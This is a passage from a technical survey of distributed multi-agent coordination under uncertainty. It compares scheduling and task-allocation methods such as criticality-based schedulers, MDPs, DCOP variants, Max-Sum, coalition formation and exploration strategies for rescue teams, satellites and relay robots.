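An independent organisation built 448 test missions with help from two of the designers of TAEMS, the language on which C_TAEMS is based. The missions had between 25 and 100 agents and up to 13,662 nodes. Simulated time moved in one-second steps, and more than 95% of methods lasted between 3 and 14 seconds. For each mission, the best result from any system counted as 100%. The average scores were:

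| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Criticality system | 98% |
| Flexible-schedule system | 80% |
| Random insertion | 77% |
| MDP system | 56% |
| Initial schedule, unchanged | 38% |

Random insertion was a simplified version of the criticality system, and it gave idle agents randomly chosen methods. It did well partly because it acted often and partly because scheduled methods took priority over the ones it added. The low score for the unchanged schedule shows how much any reasonable reaction improved results in these missions.

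The criticality system had the best result in 436 of the 448 missions. It averaged 97% even without the initial schedule. These percentages compare the systems with one another, so 98% does not mean that its schedules were within 2% of the best possible.

Maheswaran and Szekely, who wrote the report on the evaluation, had an interest in their own system's success. The independent missions make the scores more credible, but the explanation of why the other systems did badly comes from the winning team.

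### Why modelling chance was not enough

According to Maheswaran and Szekely, one problem for the MDP agents was that they planned from their own partial view of the mission. An agent may have a choice between a high-quality method and one that looks minor but is essential to a task it cannot see. The criticality measures could carry this information across the tree, but the MDP agents had to rely on commitments to compensate for their partial view.

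The agents also had too little time to examine every possible future. If each method has three possible durations and three possible qualities, a fixed sequence of five methods has 9⁵ = 59,049 possible outcomes, and considering other orders adds more. An MDP can merge outcomes that lead to the same situation, but the number can still be very large. The agents therefore explored only part of the future and estimated the value of the rest with a quick greedy search, which takes whatever looks best at each step.

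Such an estimate can be badly wrong when later success depends on several tasks at once. The MDP agents also changed their plans less often, because they replanned only when events went beyond the situations they had already considered, whereas the criticality system updated its measures after every event.

The flexible-schedule system had a different weakness, which was that it relied on expected values. Maheswaran and Szekely imagine a method with a quality of either 0 or 10 and a duration of either 1 or 11, with both values in each pair equally likely. The system would treat it as having a quality of 5 and a duration of 6. If the deadline is 8 time steps after the start, the method appears to finish in time, but it will be late half the time.

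The research teams also submitted missions of their own, which they designed to show the strengths of their systems. Here the results were very different:

| Method | Criticality team's missions | Flexible-schedule team's missions | MDP team's missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality system | 100% | 84% | 24% |
| Flexible-schedule system | 0% | 70% | 17% |
| MDP system | 0% | 31% | 88% |
| Random insertion | 0% | 49% | 14% |

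The MDP team's missions had 12 agents and were small enough for the system to consider every possible future. Random events also affected only one agent at a time, so agents did not have to coordinate their responses. This supports the view that time limits and missing information held the MDP system back in the larger missions. The evidence is not conclusive, because the MDP team chose the problems, which also contained reward structures that the criticality measures did not capture well. A stronger test would have given the MDP system more time or information in the independent missions.

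The results therefore do not contradict Nair and Tambe's finding that an MDP produced better helicopter allocations than their COP. Their program could evaluate a small number of allocations before the mission, using a model of the whole team, whereas the Coordinators agents had seconds to choose among far more options with only part of the information.

The winning system accounted for chance by calculating the probability that each task would succeed under the current schedule, and how much a change in that probability would affect the whole mission. It did not try to predict the exact final score. Maheswaran and Szekely argue that agents should make only those changes whose effects they can judge reliably, even if this rules out some better plans.

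*Probabilistic Strengthening of Distributed Multi-Agent Schedules* describes another compromise, from Carnegie Mellon University. Each agent keeps a fast scheduler that treats outcomes as certain, but uses a separate probability analysis to improve its schedule. This lets the agents account for uncertainty without searching every possible policy.

Limiting how far ahead a team plans can also save time. *HULK* (2026), a planning method for teams that keep receiving uncertain tasks, assigns only a limited number of tasks to sub-teams at once. It uses a graph to track which tasks must come first and which must start together. It also checks that each sub-team has enough agents for the most demanding action in its sequence. Planning over a short horizon leaves fewer assignments to revise when something unexpected happens, but the planner can miss how a choice affects tasks beyond that horizon.

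### How DCOP compared

The main evaluation did not include a DCOP system, so Atlas and Decker tested theirs later. In their 2009 paper, they used some of the DARPA missions and compared each result with the best possible schedule, calculated by an offline solver. They reported that their system came very close to the DARPA teams' results.

Most earlier DCOP applications had fewer than 100 variables and no uncertainty, so Atlas and Decker saw their work as a significant step forward for the approach. They claimed only that their system was competitive with the DARPA systems.

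However, they tested their own algorithm, and used only part of the DARPA test set. Decker also knew the test problems well, because he and Garvey had written the manual for the mission generator. An outside evaluation would be more convincing. The system combined a richer translation with a new search algorithm, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from representing uncertainty.

Lesser and Corkill, in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, argue that work on DCOPs and decentralised MDPs has overlooked coordination patterns that researchers have observed in practice since the field's early years. Comparing formal models alone would be unlikely to predict the random-insertion result, for example. Filling idle time with extra work, while protecting the existing schedule, helped the team more than a sophisticated model that could not keep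 up with events.

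## Disaster-response teams: reallocating as tasks appear

After an earthquake, nobody can predict with much confidence which building will catch fire next or which road will become impassable. A rescue team can leave such events out of its model, allocate everyone using what it knows now, and solve the allocation problem again when a new fire breaks out or an ambulance gets stuck.

Reallocating as tasks appear is the strongest case for a model without chance. The team needs no probabilities, so it cannot get them wrong, and it can respond to events nobody anticipated. Each new problem is still an ordinary constraint optimisation problem, but the team has to solve these problems quickly and often. *Decentralised Coordination in RoboCup Rescue* (Ramchurn, Farinelli and colleagues, 2010) describes conditions in which there are usually more tasks than responders, each task needs a different amount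 of effort before its deadline, tasks keep appearing and disappearing, and no single agency has all the resources.

### Tasks that travel as tokens

LA-DCOP, short for low-communication approximate DCOP, is an early method for very large teams. Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues introduced it in *Allocating Tasks in Extreme Teams* (2005). It builds on the generalised assignment problem, in which agent i has a capability cᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for task j. The task uses up rᵢⱼ of the agent's resources, such as time or water, out of a total of Rᵢ. The decision aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i does task j and 0 if not. The team maximises

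Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ rᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ Rᵢ for every agent and Σᵢ aᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task. In words, nobody exceeds their resources and each task goes to at most one agent. For rescue work, the 2005 paper adds up this total over time, subtracts a cost for every step that a task waits, and lets some tasks require others to happen at the same time.

In LA-DCOP, a message called a token represents each task, and only the agent holding the token may do the task. An agent that receives a token compares its capability for the task with a threshold. If its capability is too low, it passes the token to a teammate. Otherwise it keeps the token. If it lacks the resources for all the tasks it holds, it keeps the most valuable combination it can handle and passes on the rest. A new fire adds one token without changing the rest of the allocation.

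The threshold trades quality against messages. Suppose 100 agents face 50 tasks. Each agent can do one task, and its capability is the same for all of them. The capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token goes to randomly chosen agents until one keeps it. On average, the results are:

| Threshold | Tasks allocated | Total capability | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 69 |
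| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 97 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 35 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 450 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | No end |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest possible total, but only 50 agents qualify, so the last token takes an average of 100 messages to reach the only qualified agent still free. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces the total by 7% and the number of messages by 61%. At 0.8, only 20 agents qualify and 30 tokens circulate forever.

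The right threshold depends on the number of tasks. With 80 tasks instead of 50, a threshold of 0.5 would leave 30 tasks undone and still earn 37.5, while a threshold of 0.2 would earn 48. LA-DCOP therefore needs a rough estimate of the total workload to calculate its threshold.

Joint tasks need another mechanism. If two rescues each need two agents, one agent may accept half of the first rescue and another agent half of the second, and both will wait for a partner. LA-DCOP avoids this with "potential tokens", which reserve agents for parts of a joint task. An agent that accepts one tells the agent in charge of the task and continues with other work. Once agents have accepted every part, the agent in charge confirms the assignments.

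In tests, LA-DCOP outperformed competing distributed algorithms while using orders of magnitude fewer messages, and it ran on a team of 200 agents, each with its own coordination program. Varying the threshold was a key reason it did better in a simulated disaster. These results support the claim that large teams can reallocate tasks with little communication. The team is still not robust to failure, because the assignment problem allows only one agent per task. A designer could create a second token for the same rescue, but the sum would then count the rescue twice.

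Tokens also do little to help agents agree on a timetable. Karagiannis, Vouros and colleagues, in *Overlay Networks for Task Allocation and Coordination in Large-scale Networks*, combine token passing with scheduling for police, fire and medical teams in a crisis. Well-connected agents forward each request towards people with the right skills and free time. Those people then solve a DCOP to find start times that satisfy the constraints between their tasks. If no timetable works, the group releases one or more members, recruits others and tries again until it succeeds or the deadline passes.

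### Max-Sum: adding up messages

LA-DCOP's agents decide about each token separately, whereas Max-Sum lets agents weigh their choices together while still needing only messages between neighbours. In *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm* (2008), Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues developed Max-Sum for small wireless devices, including those used in rescue robotics.

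Max-Sum works on a factor graph, which has one node for each variable and one for each constraint table, with an edge wherever a table covers a variable. An agent runs the calculations for each table. Two kinds of message pass along the edges:

- **From a variable to a table:** for each value of the variable, the sum of the latest messages from its other tables.
- **From a table to a variable:** for each value of the variable, the highest total of the table's reward and the messages from its other variables.

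In the three-rescuer example, rescuer 2 receives the same numbers as before, this time from the two tables, and again gets totals of 14 for the fire and 8 for the flood. Rescuer 2 also forwards the second table's numbers, 6 for fire and 5 for flood, to the first table, where the totals for rescuer 1 can now be calculated. If rescuer 1 goes to the fire, the best total is the larger of 8 + 6 and 3 + 5, which is 14. If it goes to the flood, the best is 4 + 6 = 10. Each rescuer ends up with the best team total for each of its own choices.

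This is exact because the graph has no cycles. In a graph with a cycle, an agent can receive back a number it sent earlier and add it again as if it were new. The messages may then never settle, or may settle on a poor assignment. Cycles are common in rescue work, since two fire engines that can both reach the same two fires form one.

In RoboCup Rescue, the disaster simulator that Nair and Tambe also used, each fire engine or ambulance can be represented by a variable whose values are the fires or casualties it can reach before their deadlines. A table for each task shows what every possible group of responders would achieve. Ramchurn and colleagues developed Fast Max-Sum for cases where the tasks change. It recalculates only the parts of the graph linking responders to tasks that have changed, and it found better solutions than other decentralised algorithms for the same problem.

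One way to deal with cycles is to cut edges until the graph is a tree. *Efficient, Superstabilizing Decentralised Optimisation for Dynamic Task Allocation Environments* (Macarthur, Farinelli and colleagues, 2010) combined this with updating only what has changed. The method used up to 99% less communication and computation than the version that starts afresh, but achieved only 60% to 88% of the optimal reward.

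Large groups cause a different problem, because a fire's table needs an entry for each group of engines that might go. If 15 engines can reach the fire, the table has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries, but if only the number of engines matters, there are just 16 different cases. *Binary max-sum for multi-team task allocation in RoboCup Rescue*, by Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues, uses yes-or-no variables to exploit such regularities. It also coordinates different kinds of team instead of allocating each one separately, which matters when, for example, police have to clear a road before fire engines can use it.

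### Coalitions that must arrive in time

Capezzuto (2021), in *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Multi-agent Coordination for Real-time Systems*, studied the kind of allocation in which travel matters most. Each task has a location, a deadline and a workload. A coalition, a group that forms for one task and then disbands, reduces the workload in each time step. The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible.

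Suppose a fire has a workload of 30 units and a deadline of 20 minutes, and each engine removes 1 unit per minute once it arrives. Engines A, B and C can arrive after 4, 8 and 14 minutes. A can do 16 units by the deadline and B can do 12, for a total of 28, so the team needs C as well. With all three, the fire is out after about 18 minutes and 40 seconds.

Capezzuto's algorithm, Cluster-based Task Scheduling (CTS), forms coalitions in much this way. Each free agent proposes itself for a nearby, urgent task that it can reach in time. The algorithm then adds agents to each task in order of arrival until the group can meet the deadline, and leaves the other agents free.

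Capezzuto compared CTS with two look-ahead algorithms, which count how many of the other known tasks the team could still complete before they allocate a task. The tests had 300 tasks and between 2 and 40 agents on a grid, with 100 random problems for each team size. The better look-ahead algorithm completed the most tasks with up to 18 agents, and CTS completed the most with 20 or more. He explains that CTS uses small coalitions, which take longer over each task, so a small team lets more tasks expire. With 40 agents, CTS was about 270 times as fast as the better look-ahead algorithm and 450 times as fast as the other.

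Planning ahead therefore helped when agents were scarce, even though this kind of look-ahead uses no probabilities and ignores tasks that have not yet appeared. In a real emergency, those tasks could make its count of future successes misleading.

A simpler version of CTS, in which agents do not communicate, performed almost as well as more elaborate methods in RoboCup Rescue. Each fire brigade chose the most useful task among those closest to it. In the least favourable case, with 21 brigades, this version scored about 10% worse than Binary Max-Sum and 5% worse than DSA, but it used as little as a hundredth of the computing time. With 40 brigades, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. These tests had no blocked roads, which removed one of the main reasons to coordinate.

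### A series of fixed problems

To distribute CTS among the agents, Capezzuto translated the coalition problem into a dynamic DCOP, a series of ordinary DCOPs, one for each time step. A standard solution is a best assignment for each DCOP in turn.

At each time step, every free agent has a variable whose possible values are the unfinished tasks it can reach before their deadlines, plus "no task". Every unfinished task has a cost function, which returns the earliest time at which the agents assigned to it could complete it, or infinity if they would miss the deadline. The agents choose values that minimise the sum of these functions.

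Taken literally, this formulation fails when there are too few agents. With two free agents and four tasks that each need at least one of them, at least two tasks have infinite cost, so every assignment has the same infinite total. A large but finite penalty would fix this. The distributed version of CTS avoids the problem because it never adds up the costs. Each agent reports its arrival time to the task it prefers, and the agent in charge of that task accepts the smallest group that can finish in time.

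Capezzuto tested this version on simulated call-outs based on London Fire Brigade records, with up to 150 agents and 3,000 tasks. It completed about the same percentage of tasks as DSA-SDP, a leading local search algorithm, with roughly a tenth of the communication and computing time. This is good evidence that a large team can keep solving such problems as tasks appear. Both algorithms only react to tasks that have already appeared, so the comparison does not measure how much a forecast would help.

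### Reserves, backups and wasted journeys

A team can solve every problem in the series optimally and still earn less overall than it could have. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (Zilberstein and Chien, 2026) gives an example with two agents, each with enough battery for one task. The first task is worth 2 if agent 1 does it and 1 if agent 2 does. A second task then appears, worth 3 if agent 1 does it and 1 if agent 2 does. The best solution to the first problem uses agent 1's battery, so agent 2 must do the second task and the team earns 2 + 1 = 3. If agent 2 had done the first task and agent 1 the second, the team would have earned 1 + 3 = 4.

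The team could not have known this at the start, but it might have had an estimate of the probability p that the second task would appear. Using agent 1 first earns 2 + p on average and saving it earns 1 + 3p, so saving it is better whenever p is above 0.5. A dynamic DCOP does not represent p, unlike models that predict changes. A designer could add a penalty for using agent 1's battery, but the correct penalty is 2p, so the designer would still need to estimate p.

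Backups raise a similar problem. Suppose there are two ambulances, a critical casualty worth 10 and a minor job worth 1. Each journey succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A model without chance sends one ambulance to each, for an apparent total of 11. What this is really worth depends on whether the second ambulance can abandon the minor job and still reach the casualty after the first one fails:

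| Plan | Total without chance | Expected total, no time to react | Expected total, time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ambulance to each | 11 | 7.7 | 9.59 |
| Both to the casualty | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

If there is time, solving the allocation problem again is better than sending a backup ambulance from the start, because the second ambulance can do other useful work unless the casualty needs it. Without enough time to reallocate, the team loses a casualty that it could probably have saved by sending a backup.

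CTS is exposed to the same risk because it chooses the smallest coalition that can meet the deadline. In the three-engine example, suppose C breaks down after 12 minutes. A and B will finish 28 of the 30 units by the deadline, so a replacement has to arrive by minute 18 to do the other 2. If the nearest free engine is more than 6 minutes away, the new solution comes too late.

Changing the allocation can also waste journeys. An engine that has driven for 6 minutes towards one fire may turn round for a slightly more valuable one, then turn again when a third appears. Each decision may be right given where the engine is at the time, but the engine has spent the whole period driving. Capezzuto's distributed algorithm prevents this by allocating new tasks only to free agents. However, this rule also prevents useful changes, such as diverting an engine on its way to a burning shed to a burning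 hospital that it is about to pass.

### Satellites: how much would foresight add?

In experiments, the benefit of planning ahead depends on the setting. In Nair and Tambe's rescue tests, a purely reactive team lost more than twice as many civilians as one that planned with good probability estimates. Evidence from Earth-observation satellites, on a much larger scale, is more favourable to re-solving the allocation as tasks appear.

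Zilberstein and Chien simulated constellations of 200 and 108 satellites that had to photograph cities around the world. Customers added and withdrew requests several times a day. The full-size problems have millions of variables, because each satellite has a yes-or-no variable for every observation it could make. A request counts as complete only when a satellite has taken the picture, since a scheduled observation is worth nothing if the customer cancels it first.

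Their algorithm, D-NSS, repairs the existing schedule after each change. Every satellite deletes cancelled requests and fills the gaps in random order. It then exchanges messages with a small group of other satellites, so that they do not all photograph the same city. For smaller problems, Zilberstein and Chien could calculate the best schedule for a planner that knew every change in advance. The table shows how far each method fell short of it, on average over ten problems:

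| Method | 200 satellites, up to 500 requests | 108 satellites, up to 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the schedule and coordinate (D-NSS) | 1.87% | 0.14% |
| Start afresh and coordinate | 2.59% | 0.48% |
| Fill schedules at random, no messages | 2.53% | 14.95% |
| Take the earliest task first, no messages | 8.37% | 15.60% |

Even perfect forecasts of the changes would have improved on D-NSS by less than 2% in these problems. This is the best argument in this literature for leaving chance out of the model. In the constellation of 108, coordination mattered far more than predicting the changes.

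The result depends on how much slack the problem has. Several satellites can usually photograph the same city, and if one misses an opportunity, another may get a chance later. Requests never changed after their time window had opened, and no satellite failed. A rescue team with one ambulance near a dying casualty has much less slack.

Solving again takes up a satellite's computing time and requires messages, and in this model the satellite misses any observation scheduled while it is planning. Zilberstein and Chien therefore let each satellite replan only if it estimates that the requests it might gain are worth the observations that it and its neighbours would miss. When few requests changed, this cut messages by 20% to 70% with almost no loss of completed requests. When planning took hours, about as long as the time window for a request, skipping some of the planning increased the number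 of completed requests by up to about 30%.

A newer method, from *Distributed Constraint Optimization via Online Learning and Iterative Pricing* (Zilberstein, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2026), finds better schedules but needs many more messages. It first uses a DCOP to assign each request to a satellite, ignoring details such as memory and the time needed to turn the camera. Each satellite then works out which of its requests it can fit in. If it has to reject one, the price of giving it that request goes up, and the satellites solve the DCOP again.

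For example, a request starts with a value of 1. If a satellite rejects it and the price rises by 0.3, assigning it to that satellite is worth only 0.7 in the next round, so a satellite that has not rejected it becomes the better choice. If the request is assigned to the first satellite again anyway, that satellite gives it a weight of 1.3 in its own schedule because it has proved difficult to place.

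In simulations with 60 satellites, D-NSS completed 99.2% of requests, compared with 87.0% for NSS, the method it extends. It also used about 1.33 million messages, compared with 84,000 for NSS. All the requests were known from the start, so the repeated solving improved a single allocation, and the tests did not measure how well D-NSS copes with change. Running it in full after every new request would multiply the number of messages, which Zilberstein and Chien were already trying to reduce.

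Both groups designed their work for FAME, a NASA mission with about 60 spacecraft. Zilberstein and colleagues expect its flight tests in 2027. Real satellites can go offline or lose a sensor, but neither group simulated these failures.

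## Mobile robots that must learn their rewards

The satellites had a value for each observation before they took it. Robots that relay radio messages can learn the signal strength at a new position only by going there and measuring it. *DCOPs Meet the Real World* (Jain, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) models this problem as a DCOP whose reward tables start out blank.

In their example, rescuers place robots around a disaster site to pass on news of victims and fires. The robots can make small moves that strengthen their radio links but do not change which other robots they can reach. Signals weaken predictably with distance, but they also bounce off walls and interfere with one another in ways that are hard to predict. Jain and colleagues assume that interference matters most, so a move of half a wavelength gives a new, random signal strength on each of the robot's links. Their real robots moved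 2.5 centimetres at a time.

### Filling in the tables

Each robot controls one variable, its position. Each link is a constraint between two robots, and the reward is the link's signal strength. The robots know the constraint graph and the probability distribution of signal strengths. They learn the reward for a pair of positions only when the two linked robots occupy those positions at the same time.

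The task lasts a fixed number of rounds, and each robot can move or stay in each round. If xᵢ(t) is the position of robot i in round t, the team's score is

R = Σₜ Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t))

where the inner sum covers every link. The researchers call this model distributed coordination of exploration and exploitation (DCEE). Exploring means trying new positions, and exploiting means using the best ones found so far.

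The reward adds up over every round, including those spent searching, so robots can end up with less in total even if they find a better position. Suppose two robots have a signal of 100 and ten rounds left, so they would earn 1,000 by staying put. If they search for four rounds at an average signal of 80 and then find a signal of 120, they earn 320 + 720 = 1,040. If the search takes six rounds, they earn only 480 + 480 = 960.

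The robots also have too little time to try every combination of positions. Two robots with 20 positions each have a table of 400 entries, and 100 rounds can fill at most a quarter of it. When a neighbour moves, a robot's record of its own best position may become useless, because that record applied to the neighbour's old position.

### Five ways to value an untried position

All five of Jain and colleagues' strategies build on the local search algorithm MGM. Each robot announces its expected gain as a bid, and the highest bidder in each neighbourhood moves. The strategies differ in how they calculate the bid.

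The two simplest methods, SE-Optimistic and SE-Mean, use a fixed estimate of the signals at a new position. SE-Optimistic assumes the maximum signal on every link, while SE-Mean assumes the average. In the simulations, signals averaged 100 and could not exceed 200. Under SE-Optimistic, a robot with ten links at 100 would therefore bid 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, and a robot with two links at 60 would bid only 400 − 120 = 280. The first robot would move even though its signals were already average. Under SE-Mean, the bids would be 0 and 80, so the second robot would move instead.

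This problem appeared in the simulations. In random graphs with a third of all possible links, 40% of the robots moved under SE-Mean but only 18.5% under SE-Optimistic, because robots with many links kept winning.

The other three strategies take the remaining time into account. BE-Stay is for robots that cannot reliably return to an earlier position. With a current reward R and T rounds left, it compares staying, which earns RT, with exploring:

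V(R, T) = max{RT, Σₓ P(x)[x + V(x, T − 1)]}

Here P(x) is the probability that a new position gives a reward of x, and V is zero when no rounds are left. Suppose a robot has one link at 110 and new positions are equally likely to give 60, 100 or 140. With two rounds left, staying earns 220 and exploring earns about 213 on average. With three, staying earns 330 and exploring earns about 336 on average, so the robot should move. A robot using SE-Mean would stay in both cases, and one using SE-Optimistic would move in both.

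BE-Backtrack lets a robot go back to its best known position. It chooses the number of rounds to explore, tₑ, that maximises

tₑμ + tₛ × E[max(R_b, best of tₑ new positions)]

where μ is the average reward, R_b is the best reward so far, E is the expected value and tₛ is the number of rounds left after the robot returns. The benefit of further search shrinks quickly. With the signals in the simulations, the best of ten positions on a single link averages about 125, and the best of twenty about 130.

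A robot that wins the bidding under BE-Backtrack explores for all tₑ rounds while its neighbours stand still. BE-Rebid uses the same calculation, but every robot repeats it and bids again in each round, so a robot that finds a strong signal early can stop and let a neighbour move.

### Results when robots moved one at a time

Jain and colleagues measured each strategy on a scale from 0, for robots that never moved, to 1, for MGM with the complete reward tables. MGM is a local search, so a score of 1 is not necessarily the best possible result.

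BE-Rebid had the highest score in almost every setting. The experiments covered tasks of 5 to 100 rounds with 10 robots, teams of 5 to 50 robots, and varying numbers of links in a team of 20. The best strategies achieved up to 80% of the gain that MGM made with full information. In five-round tasks, though, every strategy except SE-Optimistic did about equally well, because there was little time to explore. In fully connected graphs, where only one robot could move per round, SE-Optimistic did about as well as BE-Rebid.

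One run with 20 robots in a chain shows why bidding again helped. BE-Backtrack explored for 76 rounds and finished with a signal about 1% stronger than BE-Rebid's, but BE-Rebid explored for 36 rounds and its total reward was about 1% higher. The published values are too large for a chain with 19 links and a maximum signal of 200, so only the comparison between the two methods is useful.

The first physical test used three mobile robots and a fixed radio, 5 to 10 metres apart and out of each other's sight. Over 20 rounds, BE-Rebid gained more than SE-Mean in the chain and random graphs, but less in the fully connected graph. Both methods improved on the starting positions in all three graphs. Five runs per graph were too few to show statistically significant differences between the methods.

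The unknown rewards were the new part of this test. Jain and colleagues describe it as the first test of DCOPs on physical distributed hardware, but the radar team had already run ADOPT-SC on real radars.

### Moving in pairs

When the rewards are known, changing together can help, as it did when C and D rescheduled their meeting. An example from Jain and colleagues has three agents, each choosing 0 or 1, with these rewards:

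| Choices | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 7 | 15 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 9 |

If all three choose 1, they earn 12, and any agent that changes alone lowers the total. If agents 2 and 3 change together, the total rises to 17. Agent 1 can then change too, which raises the total to 22.

The parameter k is the size of the largest group of robots that can decide on a change together. With k = 1, each robot bids for itself. With k = 2, each robot offers to move with the neighbour that would bring the largest expected joint gain, and accepts the best offer it receives. A pair adds up its expected gains, counting the shared link once, and bids against its neighbours. A robot without a partner bids alone.

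Taylor, Jain and colleagues (2010) found in *When Should There be a "Me" in "Team"?* that when a team had to explore, moving in pairs could lower its total reward, even without counting the extra messages. They called this loss the team uncertainty penalty. Researchers had expected larger groups to gain more reward, although they need more messages and computation.

*Towards a Theoretic Understanding of DCEE* (Alfeld, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) shows the contrast in simulations with ten agents and 50 rounds. When the agents knew the rewards, their total gain rose with each increase in k from 1 to 3, in chains and in fully connected graphs. When they had to discover the rewards using SE-Optimistic, larger groups still helped in fully connected graphs but lowered the gain in chains.

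The review by Taylor and colleagues compares single moves with pairs for four strategies. The table shows which did better:

| Strategy | Chain, or one third of possible links | Two thirds of possible links, or all |
|---|---|---|
| SE-Optimistic | Single moves | Pairs |
| BE-Rebid | Single moves | Pairs |
| SE-Mean | Pairs | Pairs |
| BE-Stay | Pairs | Pairs |

The losses in chains were statistically significant, but BE-Rebid's loss in graphs with a third of the links could have been due to chance. In further simulations that varied the team size and the length of the task, the shape of the graph remained the most important factor.

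Alfeld and colleagues repeated the SE-Optimistic comparison with five physical robots, running each setting ten times. Single moves again gained more in the chain, and pairs gained more in the fully connected graph. The researchers could not return the robots to exactly the same starting positions. In the fully connected graph, the initial reward averaged 574 for the single-move runs and 506 for the pairs, so the pairs had more room to improve. This could explain some of the pairs' advantage in that graph, but it does not explain their smaller gains in the chain.

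### Why pairs can earn less

Taylor and colleagues give two reasons. A pair changes more links than a single robot, so each change may be worth less, and SE-Optimistic and BE-Rebid make such changes too readily.

Take an invented chain of four robots, A to D, whose three links have signals of 70, 80 and 140. New signals average 100 and cannot exceed 200. Under SE-Optimistic, the main options are:

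| Who moves | Links that change | Bid | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 70 and 80 | 250 | 50 |
| B and C | 70, 80 and 140 | 310 | 10 |

With single moves, B wins and the team keeps its excellent link at 140. With pairs, B and C win because the optimistic estimate counts a possible gain of 60 even on that link. Under SE-Mean, the bids would equal the true expected gains, so that link would lower the pair's bid.

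This fits the finding that the two more cautious strategies benefited from pairs. It also suggests that making robots more selective about joint moves would help. Taylor and colleagues report that the loss shrank when they discouraged joint moves with low bids or discounted uncertain gains.

Alfeld and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many robots can move in one round. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 raises that number from one to two in a fully connected team of five, and from two to three in a ring of five. They calculated the best reward among all the combinations of positions the team could reach, and found that it improved much more when the number of moving robots rose from one to two than when it rose from two to three. Pairs should therefore help most in the fully connected graph.

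This explains why pairs might bring little benefit in a sparse graph, but not why they would do harm, since having more combinations within reach can never lower the best reward among them. The calculation also assumes that the team knows every reward within reach. In seven rounds, two robots with one link could reach any of 64 combinations, but they would have measured only eight, including the starting one.

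Alfeld and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes from the level of teamwork rather than from particular algorithms. The results for SE-Mean and BE-Stay make this hard to accept as a general rule. The option to move in pairs could not hurt a team that made the best use of its information, because the team could always choose a single move instead. The robots lost reward because they chose moves using simple estimates that ignored much of what the rest of the team might do, so their losses do not contradict Pynadath and Tambe's proof that free communication cannot hurt an optimal team.

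### Fixed signals and noisy ones

DCEE assumes that rewards are unknown but fixed, so once two robots have measured a link, the measurement stays correct for the rest of the task. It does not model a robot that breaks down or fails to complete a move, or a closed door that changes the signals without anyone noticing.

Real robots only approximate these assumptions. Jain and colleagues' robots waited a second for the signals to settle and then averaged ten readings. They estimated their positions from their own movements, and an error of 2.5 centimetres when returning to an earlier position could leave a robot with a signal unrelated to the one it had measured there. BE-Stay avoids this problem by never returning to earlier positions, but it earned less reward than BE-Rebid in the simulations.

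*DCOPs and Bandits* (Stranders, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2012) drops the assumption that the same positions always give the same reward. It models each constraint as a multi-armed bandit, in which every choice gives a random reward from an unknown distribution. A single measurement may be misleading, so agents have to try promising combinations repeatedly.

Their algorithm, HEIST, gives each combination a bonus for being uncertain. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, it chooses the assignment that maximises

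Σⱼ mⱼ + √(2 ln t × Σⱼ 1/nⱼ)

where t is the current round, mⱼ is the average reward so far from constraint j for the chosen values, and nⱼ is the number of times the agents have tried them. The bonus falls as they gather more evidence.

An ordinary DCOP algorithm cannot maximise this expression because the bonus for several constraints is not the sum of their separate bonuses. In round 100, a constraint with four trials has a bonus of about 1.52, but two such constraints together have a bonus of about 2.15, not 3.03. HEIST's messages therefore carry the averages and the squared bonuses separately. Stranders and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, HEIST's losses from exploring grow as slowly as possible. In their tests, it outperformed other methods by up to 1.5 orders of magnitude. HEIST assumes that the reward distributions stay the same, so it does not handle a hidden change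 either.

*Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures* (2019) presents a later method that also learns rewards that depend on small groups of neighbours. The paper proves that the method's total losses grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

*Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards* (2025) studies teams, such as groups of drones, that do not know how many agents each task needs. The radar designers could specify that a target needed three radars, but these drones have to discover the number by trying. A task gives no reward until enough drones attempt it together, and some tasks are decoys. Because the rewards are random, even a large enough group may get nothing on a given attempt, so the drones cannot tell from one failure whether to send more drones or give up.

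## Task allocation with random or unknown task states

The relay robots could measure the signal at one position and then try another, but a rescue crew that picks the wrong building may not get a second chance. It has to choose without knowing what it will find. Several extensions of the DCOP address such choices by adding chance variables, which affect the rewards but are not controlled by any agent.

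*Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards* (Wu and Jennings, 2014) gives each task a hidden state. For example, the road to a casualty may be blocked, or a food store may already be contaminated. The agents know each task's reward in every possible state, but not which state the task is in or how likely each state is.

Let Uⱼ(s, x) be the reward from task j in state s under the assignment x, and let bⱼ(s) be the probability of that state. The expected total is

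V(b, x) = Σⱼ Σₛ bⱼ(s) Uⱼ(s, x)

If the agents knew b, they could maximise V as an ordinary DCOP. Since they don't, Wu and Jennings use regret, which is the difference between what an assignment earns and what the best assignment would have earned under the same probabilities. They look for the assignment x that solves

min over x, max over b and x* of [V(b, x*) − V(b, x)]

This is the minimax-regret rule used earlier for a scout with an unknown chance of survival. If b can be anything, there is always a worst case in which each task is definitely in one state, because a mixture of states only averages their regrets.

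### A school and a clinic

Suppose one crew can go to either a school or a clinic, and each has three possible states:

| Task | Reward in each state | Average if equally likely | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0, 1 or 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Clinic | 5, 6 or 7 | 6 | 9 |

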